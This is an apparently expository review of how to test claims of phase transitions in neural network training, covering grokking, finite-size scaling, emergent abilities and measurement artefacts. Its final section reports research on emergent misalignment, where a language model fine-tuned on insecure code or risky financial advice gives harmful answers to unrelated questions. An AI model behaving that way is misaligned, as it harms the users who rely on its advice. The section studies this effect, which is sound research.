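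The variance between runs has two parts, the spread between seeds on the same data and the spread between data sets after averaging over seeds. They are worth separating because in some disordered magnets they grow at different rates near the transition. Bi and colleagues' seeds share one split at each setting, so their variance contains only the first part, and their results cannot show how far the curve for a given modulus would move with a different draw of training pairs. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* uses a different split for each seed, which mixes the two parts. Ten splits with ten seeds each would be enough to separate them roughly.

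### The tests and how they fail

Most of the tests follow from one assumption about continuous transitions. Near the critical value $f_c$ of a control parameter $f$, the correlation length grows as $|f-f_c|^{-\nu}$, and a finite system behaves differently from an infinite one only when this length becomes comparable to its own linear size $L$. The order parameter then has the form

$$m(f,L) = L^{-\beta/\nu}\,\mathcal F\big[(f-f_c)\,L^{1/\nu}\big],$$

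where $\beta$ is the order parameter's critical exponent and $\mathcal F$ is the same function for every size. Distance has no meaning in the Curie–Weiss magnet, so there the number of spins replaces $L$. Its magnetization is $N^{-1/4}$ times a function of $(T-T_c)\sqrt N$.

**Sharpening.** The range of $f$ over which the change occurs should shrink toward zero as $L^{-1/\nu}$. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, it shrinks from roughly 0.1 in temperature for 100 spins to 0.01 for 10,000. At a crossover, the curves approach a fixed shape instead. The width of the change, for example the interval in which the variable goes from 10% to 90% of the way between its two levels, is a safer measure of sharpening than the slope. The slope also increases if the variable covers a wider range in larger systems.

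The Binder cumulant $U_4$ depends only on the ratio of the fourth moment of $m$ to the square of its second moment, so the prefactor $L^{-\beta/\nu}$ cancels. The cumulant therefore has the same value at $f_c$ for all large systems (about 0.27 in the Curie–Weiss magnet), and the curves for different sizes cross there. Curves for small systems may cross at a slightly different point, but the crossings should converge as the sizes increase. If they keep drifting, or if the curves never meet, the data do not support a common critical point.

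This test works only if $m=0$ has a meaning, because adding a constant to $m$ changes the cumulant. If $m$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$U_4 = \frac23\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}\right)^2.$$

Two curves then cross wherever the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is the same at both sizes, whether or not that point is critical.

**Growth of the susceptibility peak.** The peak of $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)/T$ keeps growing with system size at either kind of transition and levels off at a crossover. The factor $N$ is essential. In the Curie–Weiss magnet at $T_c$, for example, the variance falls as $1/\sqrt N$, but its product with $N$ grows.

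**Data collapse.** When $m\,L^{\beta/\nu}$ is plotted against $(f-f_c)L^{1/\nu}$, the curves for all sizes should coincide. However, adjusting the three parameters $f_c$, $\beta/\nu$ and $1/\nu$ can often make a handful of smooth curves overlap. A better test is to fit the parameters using some of the sizes, then check whether the same values make the curves for the remaining sizes coincide too.

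In a seed ensemble, a first-order transition would appear as two groups of runs at the same setting, giving the histogram of the order parameter $m$ two peaks. The Binder cumulant $U_4$ can hint at this split. If a share $w$ of the runs has one large value of $m$ and the rest have values near zero, then $U_4 = 1-1/(3w)$, which is negative when $w$ is below one third. Physicists therefore treat a negative minimum that deepens with system size as a sign of a first-order transition. The cumulant uses fourth powers, which are very sensitive to outliers, so one should also look at the histogram.

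To test for hysteresis, one could train a network at high weight decay until the chosen variable stops changing, then lower the weight decay slightly and continue training from the same weights. After repeating this down to low weight decay, one would go back up in the same steps. If the two sweeps differ, one has to repeat them more slowly, because a difference caused only by lag will disappear. A difference that persists, and persists longer in larger systems, is evidence of a metastable state. One could also remove training examples from a network that has already generalized and see whether it keeps its solution at fractions of the training data where new networks never find one. Bi and colleagues start every network from random weights, so their experiment cannot reveal hysteresis.

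### A transition with a known location

The network of Park and colleagues only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. The correct matrix is $W^*=uv^T$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. The entries of $W$ start as random numbers with variance $\sigma_W^2/D$. With unlimited data, one step of gradient descent with step size $\epsilon$ gives

$$W' = (1-\epsilon)W + \epsilon W^*,$$

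so the step shrinks the random part and adds some of the correct matrix.

The order parameter is $q^2$, the squared overlap between $u$ and the leading eigenvector of $W'W'^T$. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix of this kind fill a band with a sharp edge. A weak signal stays hidden in the band, and the leading eigenvector has no relation to $u$. Once the signal is strong enough, one eigenvalue leaves the band and its eigenvector begins to align with $u$. Mathematicians call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. It occurs at the step size

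$$\epsilon_c = \left(1+\frac{1}{r^{1/4}\sigma_W}\right)^{-1}, \qquad r=\frac ND.$$

For $r=0.5$ and $\sigma_W=1$, the critical step size is 0.457. For an infinite matrix, the formula gives $q^2=0$ up to that step size, $q^2=0.33$ at a step size of 0.5 and $q^2=0.74$ at 0.6.

Park and colleagues simulated matrices with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 rows. As the matrices grow, the overlap curves approach the calculated curve. The Binder curves cross at a single step size that matches the theory, and the rescaled curves collapse onto one curve. The tests can therefore detect a real transition in an ensemble of random initializations. The tests also work with a variable that is never negative, which supports Bi and colleagues' decision to compute Binder cumulants for a variable without a sign symmetry. But $q^2$ has a natural zero, since unrelated directions in a large space have almost no overlap.

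A negative cumulant need not indicate a first-order transition. In the same example, Park and colleagues substitute $q^2$ for $m$. When the leading eigenvector is unrelated to $u$, the overlap $q$ is approximately normally distributed, and the cumulant of $q^2$ is about $-2.9$. The cumulant is therefore strongly negative throughout the disordered phase, even though the overlap rises continuously from zero at the transition.

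The critical step size also depends on training time. After $t$ steps, it satisfies $(1-\epsilon)^t = 1/(1+r^{1/4}\sigma_W)$. In the example above it falls from 0.457 after one step to about 0.024 after 25, and with enough steps the network learns the correct matrix at any step size between 0 and 1. For any fixed number of steps, the transition is genuine in the large-size limit, but it separates networks that have aligned by then from those that have not yet aligned. If every run stops at the same step, the finite-size tests alone cannot distinguish this transition from one between two lasting phases.

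Because $u$ is unknown in practice, Park and colleagues also compare the leading eigenvectors of runs with different seeds. They show that, in the solvable model, the overlap between runs equals $q^2$ for large matrices. They then apply a version of this comparison that uses several directions to networks that estimate people's ages from photographs. At large step sizes, the leading direction agrees across seeds but mostly follows the main variation among the photographs rather than anything specific to age, so agreement between runs can mislead. They also map four regions by step size and initial variance, but they do not test whether the borders sharpen with size.

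### Grokking with the modulus as system size

Bi and colleagues apply most of these tests to modular addition, using a two-layer transformer with a width of 128. Their first sweep covers 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80 and 50 seeds, for a total of 6,500 networks for addition alone. For each network, they average the spectral contrast over the last 40 measurements, or about 1,000 steps. A second sweep covers six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

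The contrast rises more steeply with the training fraction when the modulus is larger. In the first sweep, the Binder curves for different moduli cross near a fraction of 0.39, and the crossings do not drift significantly with size. In the second sweep, the curves cross near 0.418, and the spread of the crossings is 0.019 instead of 0.057. The variance between seeds has a peak that is higher for larger moduli. Bi and colleagues fit this increase with a power law and with a curve that levels off, a constant times $1-e^{-bp}$, and compare the fits by the Akaike information criterion, which combines squared error with the number of parameters. The power law fits better by this criterion, with a difference of 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second.

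The evidence on the order of the transition conflicts. In the first sweep, the minimum of the Binder cumulant extrapolates to 0.001 ± 0.157 at infinite modulus, which would suit a continuous transition. In the second, it becomes negative at the two largest primes and extrapolates to $-0.67$ ± 0.11, which would suit a first-order transition, but the histograms have only one peak. Bi and colleagues leave the order unresolved. They also report that data collapse failed, because their estimates of $1/\nu$ range from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compare.

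This is the most thorough finite-size study of grokking discussed here, and it states in advance which results would have counted against a transition. Whether its results support a transition depends mainly on how the spectral contrast behaves in these tests.

The contrast is zero when the five leading directions hold exactly half of the total variation, but nothing about the task makes that point special. An equally reasonable variable compares the average variation per direction among the leading five with the average among the rest. With 128 directions, this adds $\ln(123/5)\approx3.2$ to every value. The new variable's zero is better justified, because it occurs when the variation is spread evenly, but the shift changes the Binder curves.

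Suppose that at some training fraction the contrast is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for one modulus, and with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for a larger one. Both cumulants are 0.43, so the curves cross. Adding 3.2 to every value changes the cumulants to 0.62 and 0.57, so the crossing moves or disappears. Bi and colleagues varied the cutoff. Three leading directions gave much the same crossings as five, which is somewhat reassuring, but ten gave a weaker separation. Recomputing the crossings with the shifted contrast would require no new training.

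The negative cumulants have a similar weakness. In a set of 50 networks, a single network with 4.6 times the contrast of the other 49 produces a cumulant of $-0.67$. The histogram test would not flag this case, because it requires balanced groups on the two sides of a gap. A few unusual runs could explain why the cumulant looks first-order and the histogram does not. The cumulant also depends on the choice of zero, since outliers affect it less if all values lie far from zero.

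The way Bi and colleagues calculate the susceptibility is also a problem. They multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is 50 at every modulus, rather than by the size of the system. They correctly point out that a constant factor does not affect whether the peak grows, but this means they are testing whether the variance itself grows. In a magnet, as the system gets larger, the variance shrinks at a continuous transition and levels off at a first-order transition. If the variance grew without limit, larger systems would be less and less predictable, which conflicts with the requirement that an order parameter settle to a definite value.

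This variance might grow simply because the low and high levels of contrast move further apart as the modulus grows. If half of the runs end at each level, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the levels, so increasing the difference from 4 to 6 raises the variance from 4 to 9. The contrast has no upper limit, and Bi and colleagues mention that their curves shift upward at the largest primes. One would have to divide the variance by the squared difference between the levels before interpreting its growth.

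The difference of 16.8 between the fits is also less decisive than it looks, because it rests on only six points if each modulus contributes one peak. The alternative curve starts at zero and bends downward from the start, so it fits poorly whenever the peak grows faster than the modulus, even if the peak would stop growing at larger moduli. An S-shaped curve that levels off later would be a fairer comparison. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out only one simple kind of crossover.

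Bi and colleagues hold the network's width fixed at 128, which may matter as much as the quantities they vary. At this width, the network can give each number its own perpendicular direction only up to a modulus of 127. The first sweep includes moduli on both sides of this limit, while the second includes only moduli above it. Bi and colleagues expect width to become a bottleneck well beyond the range they tested, but it may already affect the comparison. Repeating the sweep with a width of 256 would show whether the crossing stays near 0.4.

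The other is the limit of 40,000 steps. At a training fraction of 0.4, there are 1,123 training pairs for a modulus of 53 and about 63,000 for a modulus of 397. With 512 pairs per step, a full run passes through the smaller training set more than 10,000 times but the larger one only about 320 times. If the crossing moved to lower fractions after 80,000 or 160,000 steps, it would resemble the critical step size of Park and colleagues, which exists for each training time but keeps shifting as training time increases.

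Bi and colleagues have shown that the change in spectral contrast becomes steeper as the modulus increases, for one architecture and one training schedule. They found similar patterns for subtraction, with a crossing near 0.465, and multiplication, with a crossing near 0.431. It remains unclear whether this steepening is a phase transition.

### Critical exponents from merging neurons

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* makes the stronger claim that grokking has five critical exponents, and that two methods of measuring them give values that differ by only 1 to 10%. The network has 500 hidden neurons and learns addition modulo 97 from half of the addition table. All 30 runs reach 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. Training epoch takes the place of temperature, and the order parameter is $S$, the sum of all squared weights.

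Weight decay penalizes $S$ directly, so $S$ has a natural conjugate field, which is rare for variables in neural networks. The correspondence is only approximate, because the optimizer applies weight decay separately from the loss. But $S$ is positive before and after grokking and changes smoothly from one level to another. To get an exponent, the researchers subtract the value of $S$ at epoch 145, where the average test accuracy rises fastest, and fit a power law to the difference. The variance of $S$ peaks at epoch 118, which one would not expect if the critical point were at 145. In a finite system, the variance can peak away from the critical point, but the peak should approach it as the system grows.

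Such fits can produce an exponent from a curve that has no singularity. The fit for $S$ uses epochs 180 to 256, by which time nearly every run has finished learning. If $t=(e-145)/145$, where $e$ is the epoch, this window runs from $t=0.24$ to $t=0.77$. Over that range, an exponential approach to a final value, $1-\exp(-2.5t)$, has an average slope of about 0.55 on a log-log plot, and the reported exponent is 0.545. The heat-capacity and susceptibility exponents come from two other windows, epochs 107 to 133 and 153 to 171.

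The other method imitates the renormalization group, which repeatedly merges neighbouring spins. Hidden neurons have no positions, so the researchers arrange all 500 on a line, with strongly coupled neurons close together. They define the coupling between two neurons as the second derivative of the loss with respect to the neurons' squared weights. The nearest 2.5% of pairs are on average only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest 2.5%. If every neuron interacts appreciably with every other, the network resembles the Curie–Weiss magnet more than a chain. The researchers show that coupling does not decline with distance when the neurons are ordered randomly, but sorting by coupling strength will generally produce some decline even if the couplings are random. A better control would shuffle the couplings between neurons and then sort the neurons again.

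Next, they merge neighbouring neurons in pairs and record how the average couplings between nearest and next-nearest neighbours change. They repeat this for 13 epochs and five values of weight decay and fit a linear map from the old couplings to the new. Its eigenvalues are $+1.571$ and $-1.616$. In the renormalization group, an eigenvalue larger than 1 means that a small deviation from the critical point grows with each merge. But here each new coupling is the sum of four old ones, so couplings of equal sign and size would grow fourfold in any network, whether or not it is critical. The formulas for the exponents also apply only at a fixed point, where merging leaves the couplings unchanged, but the researchers chose their point by test accuracy.

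The negative eigenvalue, $-1.616$, is another difficulty. Each merging halves the number of neurons, so an eigenvalue should equal $2^y$ for some real $y$, which is always positive. Taken literally, a negative eigenvalue means that a deviation changes sign with every merging. The researchers attribute the negative sign to having reduced the couplings to two averages, and they use the absolute value. The resulting exponents are $y_t=0.692$ for the direction they link to training time and $y_h=0.652$ for the direction they link to weight decay.

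$y_t$ and $y_h$ are almost equal because the diagonal entries of the fitted map nearly cancel, which forces its eigenvalues to have opposite signs and similar sizes. The five exponents follow from $y_t$ and $y_h$ by standard formulas, so they depend on little more than one number. If $y_t$ and $y_h$ were both exactly 2/3, the formulas would give the values in the last column.

| Exponent | From merging neurons | From direct fits | With $y_t=y_h=2/3$ |
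|---|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity, $\alpha$ | 0.556 | 0.549 | 0.5 |
| Order parameter, $\beta$ | 0.503 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| Susceptibility, $\gamma$ | 0.438 | 0.480 | 0.5 |
| Correlation length, $\nu$ | 1.444 | 1.400 | 1.5 |
| Response to the field, $\delta$ | 1.870 | 2.001 | 2 |

The last column also agrees with every direct fit to within 10%, so five matching exponents are much weaker evidence than five independent predictions would be.

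The eigenvalues are also uncertain because the fit gives most of its 65 points almost no weight. Points five epochs from the centre have a weight of 0.21, and points one unit of weight decay away have 0.05. By a common measure, the effective sample is about 2.3 points, fewer than the three coefficients in each row of the map. Repeating the fit with wider and narrower weighting windows would show how much the eigenvalues depend on the window's width.

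The estimate of $\nu$ is the strongest candidate for a finite-size test because it compares seven moduli. The epoch at which a run reaches 50% test accuracy varies less between runs, relative to its mean, when the modulus is larger. This decrease gives the exponent 1.400, and 350 runs collapse well onto a single curve when rescaled with the value from merging neurons. But larger moduli also come with more training pairs, whose random variation averages out, so runs would become more alike even if learning were smooth in every one.

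### Pruning and gradient avalanches

Pan and colleagues study how removing neurons affects a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They set the dropout rate separately for training and testing, train on 10,000 to 60,000 images, and average the test loss over 20 runs, each with 100 random choices of missing neurons. At low dropout, the test loss falls as a power of the number of training images. When they train with little dropout but remove many neurons in testing, the loss rises with the number of training images. With 10% dropout in training, the loss curves for different amounts of data cross at a testing dropout rate of about 60%. They see this as evidence of a transition and conjecture that it resembles the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition of the XY model.

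A crossing of loss curves is weaker evidence of a transition than a crossing of Binder curves. If more data helps on one side and hurts on the other, there must be a point in between where it makes no difference, even if the change is smooth. All the curves meet near the same point, which is more informative, but the amount of data varies only by a factor of 6. A Kosterlitz-Thouless transition is particularly hard to identify from such a narrow range, because the XY model's average arrow shrinks so slowly as the lattice grows. It is also unclear why more training images should count as a larger system, when the parts that Pan and colleagues remove are neurons. They found similar phases in networks 50 to 200 neurons wide, and one could use those widths to test whether the boundary sharpens as the network gets wider.

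*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* studies networks with 81 to 2,001 weights that learn XOR, a function with four possible inputs. The training and test data are the same four examples, so delayed generalization cannot occur. Ping Wang generates avalanches by placing all the weights on an artificial random graph. Whenever a weight's gradient is among the largest 10%, it passes 30% of that gradient to its neighbours, which may then exceed the threshold and do the same. The size of the largest avalanche grows as $N^D$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the effective dimension. $D$ is about 0.90 before the network learns the task and rises to about 1.2 during training. Random gradients give 0.99.

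The difference suggests that gradients become more correlated during learning, and Wang reports the same pattern for addition modulo 59 in a companion study. But the fit for $D$ uses all sizes at once, so there are no separate curves to show whether the change gets sharper as size increases. At $D = 1$, the largest avalanche grows in proportion to the number of weights, and a smoothly changing exponent can pass through this value without any singularity.

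## Abrupt changes that are not phase transitions

Steep curves are common in systems that have no phase transition. An easy way to produce one is to score a gradually improving network by a rule that gives no partial credit.

### Scores without partial credit

Suppose a language model writes a 50-token answer and gets credit only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability 0.90, independently of the others, the model succeeds 0.5% of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds 7.7% of the time, and at 0.99, 60.5%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 0.5, in proportion to the error rate per token.

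Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to question "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones appear to gain suddenly, at a size that nobody predicted. For illustration, they assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The probability of a correct token is then

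$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{-a}},$$

with positive constants $a$ and $c$, and the probability that all $L$ tokens are correct is

$$p(N)^L = e^{-L(N/c)^{-a}} = p\left(\frac{N}{L^{1/a}}\right).$$

The last step shows that longer answers only move the curve toward larger models, without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. With $a=0.5$, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to be as accurate on five tokens as on one, and 2,500 times as many for 50 tokens. The curve looks sharper for long answers because existing models fall on its flat start and steep middle, whereas for short answers they would all be near the top. If we treated answer length as system size, a finite-size test would find no sharpening relative to the midpoint, so this is a crossover.

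Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact accuracy on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump at the largest sizes. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact accuracy. Small test sets can hide this, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 60% chance of getting all of 100 questions wrong.

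"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified by hand: exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The 92% is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks use these two metrics. In a more direct test on the LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

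Multiple-choice grading produces a sharp benchmark curve only if the questions are similar in difficulty. The grade on each question jumps, but a benchmark averages over many questions, and if the jumps occur at widely different model sizes, the average rises slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the general case as a continuous score that counts as a success when it exceeds a threshold. If the score is normally distributed over questions with standard deviation $\sigma$, the success rate goes from 10% to 90% while the mean rises by $2.56\sigma$, so a wider spread in difficulty makes the rise more gradual.

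Zhao points out that combining easy and hard questions in one score can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Suppose that half of a benchmark is hard, and that accuracy on this half rises from 10% to 20, 30, 40 and 50% over five model sizes. On the easy half, accuracy falls from 70% to 60% and 50%, then rises to 70% and 90%. The overall score is 40% for the first three sizes, then 55% and 70%. The ability seems to appear at the fourth size, although accuracy on the hard half rose by the same amount at every step.

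### The dispute over emergent abilities

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts of the analysis, but they did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. The main reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), plots performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, against pre-training loss. Accuracy begins to improve only when this loss falls below a certain value, and the same threshold appears with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score.

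This is good evidence that the metric does not explain every case, but it does not establish a phase transition. A smooth curve can also stay near chance level for a long time before it bends, and there is no series of system sizes in which the bend becomes sharper. The loss is also a result of training, not a control parameter, and it may not determine the ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models with the same perplexity (a measure of loss) that differed greatly in what they could do when the data distribution changed.

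By 2025 the argument had moved to individual cases. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) rejects both the view that all emergence is a mirage and the view that none of it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Zhao concludes that metrics and mixtures of tasks partly explain many reported jumps, while others reflect real transitions.

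The two sides have mostly argued about whether performance changes sharply and whether the change is predictable. Neither property determines whether there is a phase transition. Raising a probability to the 50th power is smooth and invertible, so it cannot create or remove a singularity. A hard threshold can create one, but that singularity comes from the scoring rule.

A smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden changes either. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that models acquire many separate skills, and Zhao gives a simple version in which the loss is the total frequency of the skills not yet learned. Suppose the $i$-th most common skill has frequency proportional to $1/i^2$ and the model learns the skills from most to least common. Learning the 1,000th skill then lowers the remaining loss by only 0.1%, so the loss looks smooth even if the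 model learns each skill suddenly.

### Sigmoidal learning with a single variable

An individual skill can appear suddenly for reasons that involve no collective behaviour. Let $u$ be the strength of a skill, from 0 to 1, and suppose that it grows in proportion both to its present strength and to what remains to be learned:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-u_0}{u_0}e^{-t}}.$$

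If $u$ starts at $u_0 = 0.0001$, it reaches one half at $t=9.2$ and takes 4.4 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%. If it starts at 0.00000001, it reaches one half at $t=18.4$, and the rise again takes 4.4 units. On a plot of the whole run, the second curve has a longer plateau and its rise looks steeper. But the equation has only one variable, and nothing in it changes when the rise begins, so the rise is not a phase transition or even a bifurcation.

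The curve can also seem to sharpen with system size. Two random directions in a space of $N$ dimensions have a squared overlap of about $1/N$, so a larger network may well start with a smaller $u_0$. If $u_0=1/N$, the midpoint comes at about $\ln N$. Dividing time by the midpoint makes the rise about $4.4/\ln N$ wide, which is 0.48 for $N=10^4$ and 0.24 for $N=10^8$. The rescaled curve approaches a step as $N$ grows, although the width in the original time units is 4.4 at every size. Anyone who reports that a learning curve sharpens should therefore give its width both in training steps and relative to the delay.

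Differences between seeds can look like two coexisting phases. Suppose $\ln u_0$ is uniformly distributed across seeds, with $u_0$ between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-4}$. At $t=18.4$, about 38% of the runs have a strength below 0.1, 38% are above 0.9, and 24% lie in between. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* counts two-peaked distributions over seeds among the discontinuities that remain when the metric changes. The peaks in this example are real, but they arise because the runs follow the same smooth curve at different times. Longer training would move every run to the upper peak.

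The equation also describes some actual networks. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, so it can compute only what a single layer could. Its training is nonlinear all the same, because the output depends on products of weights. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved these dynamics in 2013. In the simplest case, a feature passes through a weight $a$ and then a weight $b$, and the correct overall strength is $s$. If the weights start equal, gradient descent on the loss $\frac12(s-ab)^2$ gives

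$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad u = ab.$$

A single weight would follow $du/dt = s-u$ and start improving at once. With two layers, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so learning is slow while both are small.

When the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are small and suitably aligned, each feature follows its own equation of this kind. For example, three features with strengths 4, 2 and 1, all starting at $u=10^{-8}$, reach half their final strength at $t=2.5$, 4.8 and 9.2. The total loss starts at 10.5 and falls to about 2.5, then to about 0.5 and finally to zero, with a plateau before each drop. The features do not interact, but someone who saw only this loss curve might report three phase transitions.

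### A representation and a readout that learn at different speeds

Test accuracy depends on the hidden representation and on the final layer that reads it, and the two need not improve together. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separate them by writing the network as

$$f(x) = W\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the last hidden state and $W$ the readout, the matrix that turns it into a score for each possible answer. They studied grokking in three tasks: addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on 3 of 40 binary inputs.

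To track the representation, they measured how well it separates inputs with different answers. They projected the hidden states onto random directions and found the smallest number of directions that kept the answers linearly separable at least half the time. They call this number the critical dimension, though it is unrelated to the critical point of a phase transition. The number falls as the representation improves.

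The critical dimension began falling long before test accuracy rose. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20 to 80% of its total decrease on the training data, and 5 to 50% on the test data, came before grokking began. This contradicts a strict version of an earlier account, in which the hidden features stay nearly fixed until grokking starts and then reorganize.

Chou and colleagues found that the readout was meanwhile learning in a direction that favoured the training examples. They measured how closely the gradients of the last layer matched the correct labels, separately for training and test data. The gap was typically largest after training accuracy had reached 100% and before test accuracy rose, and then it closed. It was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok. On this account, grokking is the period in which a slowly improving representation becomes good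 enough for the readout to work on unseen inputs.

The word "gradual" fits some of these results better than others. At the low end of the range, 95% of the improvement on test data came after grokking had begun, so the representation could still have changed quickly. The averages cover only three seeds, and Chou and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer. They also followed networks through training, so their results do not exclude a transition between networks trained with different amounts of data. The results do show that a jump in test accuracy is poor evidence of a jump in the representation.

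The same measurements change the interpretation of a well-known example, in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images of handwritten digits by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the hidden states and found that its accuracy fell before grokking while the critical dimension rose, so training was making the representation worse. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, both the deterioration and the delay in generalization disappeared. Final test accuracy in the original set-up was only about 80%, so this example provides little evidence about how networks normally learn to generalize.

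### Power laws without a critical point

Power laws and growing fluctuations can also mislead, as neuroscientists learned from recordings of many neurons at once. In some recordings, if you rank the patterns of active and silent neurons at each moment by how often they occur, a pattern's probability is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a relation called Zipf's law. Some researchers took this as a sign that the brain operates near a critical point. David Schwab, Ilya Nemenman and Pankaj Mehta showed in 2014 that a hidden variable affecting all the neurons can produce the same law without fine-tuning, and Laurence Aitchison and colleagues extended the argument in 2016.

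A calculation with 100 units shows how this works. Each unit is active with probability $q$, independently of the others, but $q$ itself varies from moment to moment and takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The probability of a particular pattern with $k$ active units is then exactly

$$P = \frac{1}{101\binom{100}{k}}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of patterns with $k$ active units, so a pattern's probability is inversely proportional to the number of patterns with the same $k$. Patterns with one active unit have ranks around 100, and those with ten have ranks around $2\times10^{13}$. Rank times probability stays between about 0.010 and 0.012 over this range, even though the units do not interact and there is no critical point.

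The same mechanism can produce what looks like a growing peak in the heat capacity. If we treat $-\ln P$ as an energy, the heat capacity per unit is the variance of $-\ln P$ divided by the number of units. If $q$ is 0.1 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, the heat capacity per unit is about 2.3 for 100 units and 21 for 1,000, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of units. With $q$ fixed at either value, it is below 0.5 at every size.

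Neurons in an artificial network always share such a variable, because they all respond to the same input. In a language model, a text's language, its topic and a token's position can each shift the activity of thousands of units together. A variance that grows with layer width may therefore reflect variation in the inputs. A minimal check is to repeat the measurement with the suspected variable held fixed. If the growth disappears, as it does here when $q$ is constant, it was not evidence of criticality.

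### One size, or sizes from different families

Some claims of a phase transition lack the comparison between sizes that could distinguish one from these alternatives. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, for example, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They tracked the average length of the words it produced, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, its vocabulary diversity and several statistics of the word counts. These changed together early in training, when the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They interpret this as a phase transition, with word-level coherence as the order parameter.

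The measures were chosen to be continuous in response to Schaeffer and colleagues, but each word is still scored as either correct or incorrect. If each letter fits a real word with probability 0.6, a five-letter word is correct 8% of the time. At 0.9, this rises to 59%. The agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all describe the same generated text, and a change from fragments to words would affect every one whether or not it was a transition. Training the same architecture at several widths would at least show whether the change becomes more abrupt as width increases.

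Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, do compare models of different sizes, but these come from different families: Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 billion, Llama with 8 billion, a model derived from SOLAR with about 11 billion, and MiroThinker with 30 billion. They claim that the hidden states of large models pass from a "liquid" to a "solid" phase about 42% of the way through the layers. Their order parameter for a hidden vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates is

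$$\Omega(h) = 1-\frac{\sum_i|h_i|}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}},$$

which is zero if all coordinates have the same magnitude and close to 1 if a single coordinate dominates. Its average jumps from about 0.69 to 0.90 in the 30-billion model and from 0.63 to 0.81 in the 11-billion model. In the small models it stays below 0.75.

The models differ in architecture, training data and purpose (MiroThinker is built for reasoning), so any of these, rather than size, could explain the pattern. A better series would vary size but keep the architecture, data set and training procedure the same. Alpay and Kilictas propose a finite-size scaling formula only as a hypothesis. They locate the critical depth at the largest change between neighbouring layers, but every curve that is not flat has a largest change somewhere, so this method would find a critical depth even if there were no phase transition.

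A single unusually large coordinate can largely determine the order parameter $\Omega$. For 4,096 normally distributed coordinates, $\Omega$ is about 0.20. If one coordinate is 200 times the typical size of the others, $\Omega$ rises to 0.74, and at 600 times it reaches 0.90. Transformer hidden states often have a few very large coordinates. Removing the largest coordinates and recomputing $\Omega$ would be a quick check on whether the jump in $\Omega$ involves the rest of the representation.

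### A representational transition that did not replicate

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition in the weights learned during such fine-tuning, at the same time as the change in behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this transition by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again.

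Rao and colleagues reproduced the misaligned behaviour but not its link to a transition. The direction in which the trained weights moved turned abruptly at around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn did not match the rise in harmful answers. The later phases showed repeated oscillations instead. The model also seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further misalignment, largely because the safe answers were longer. Once they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again when it returned to the risky data.

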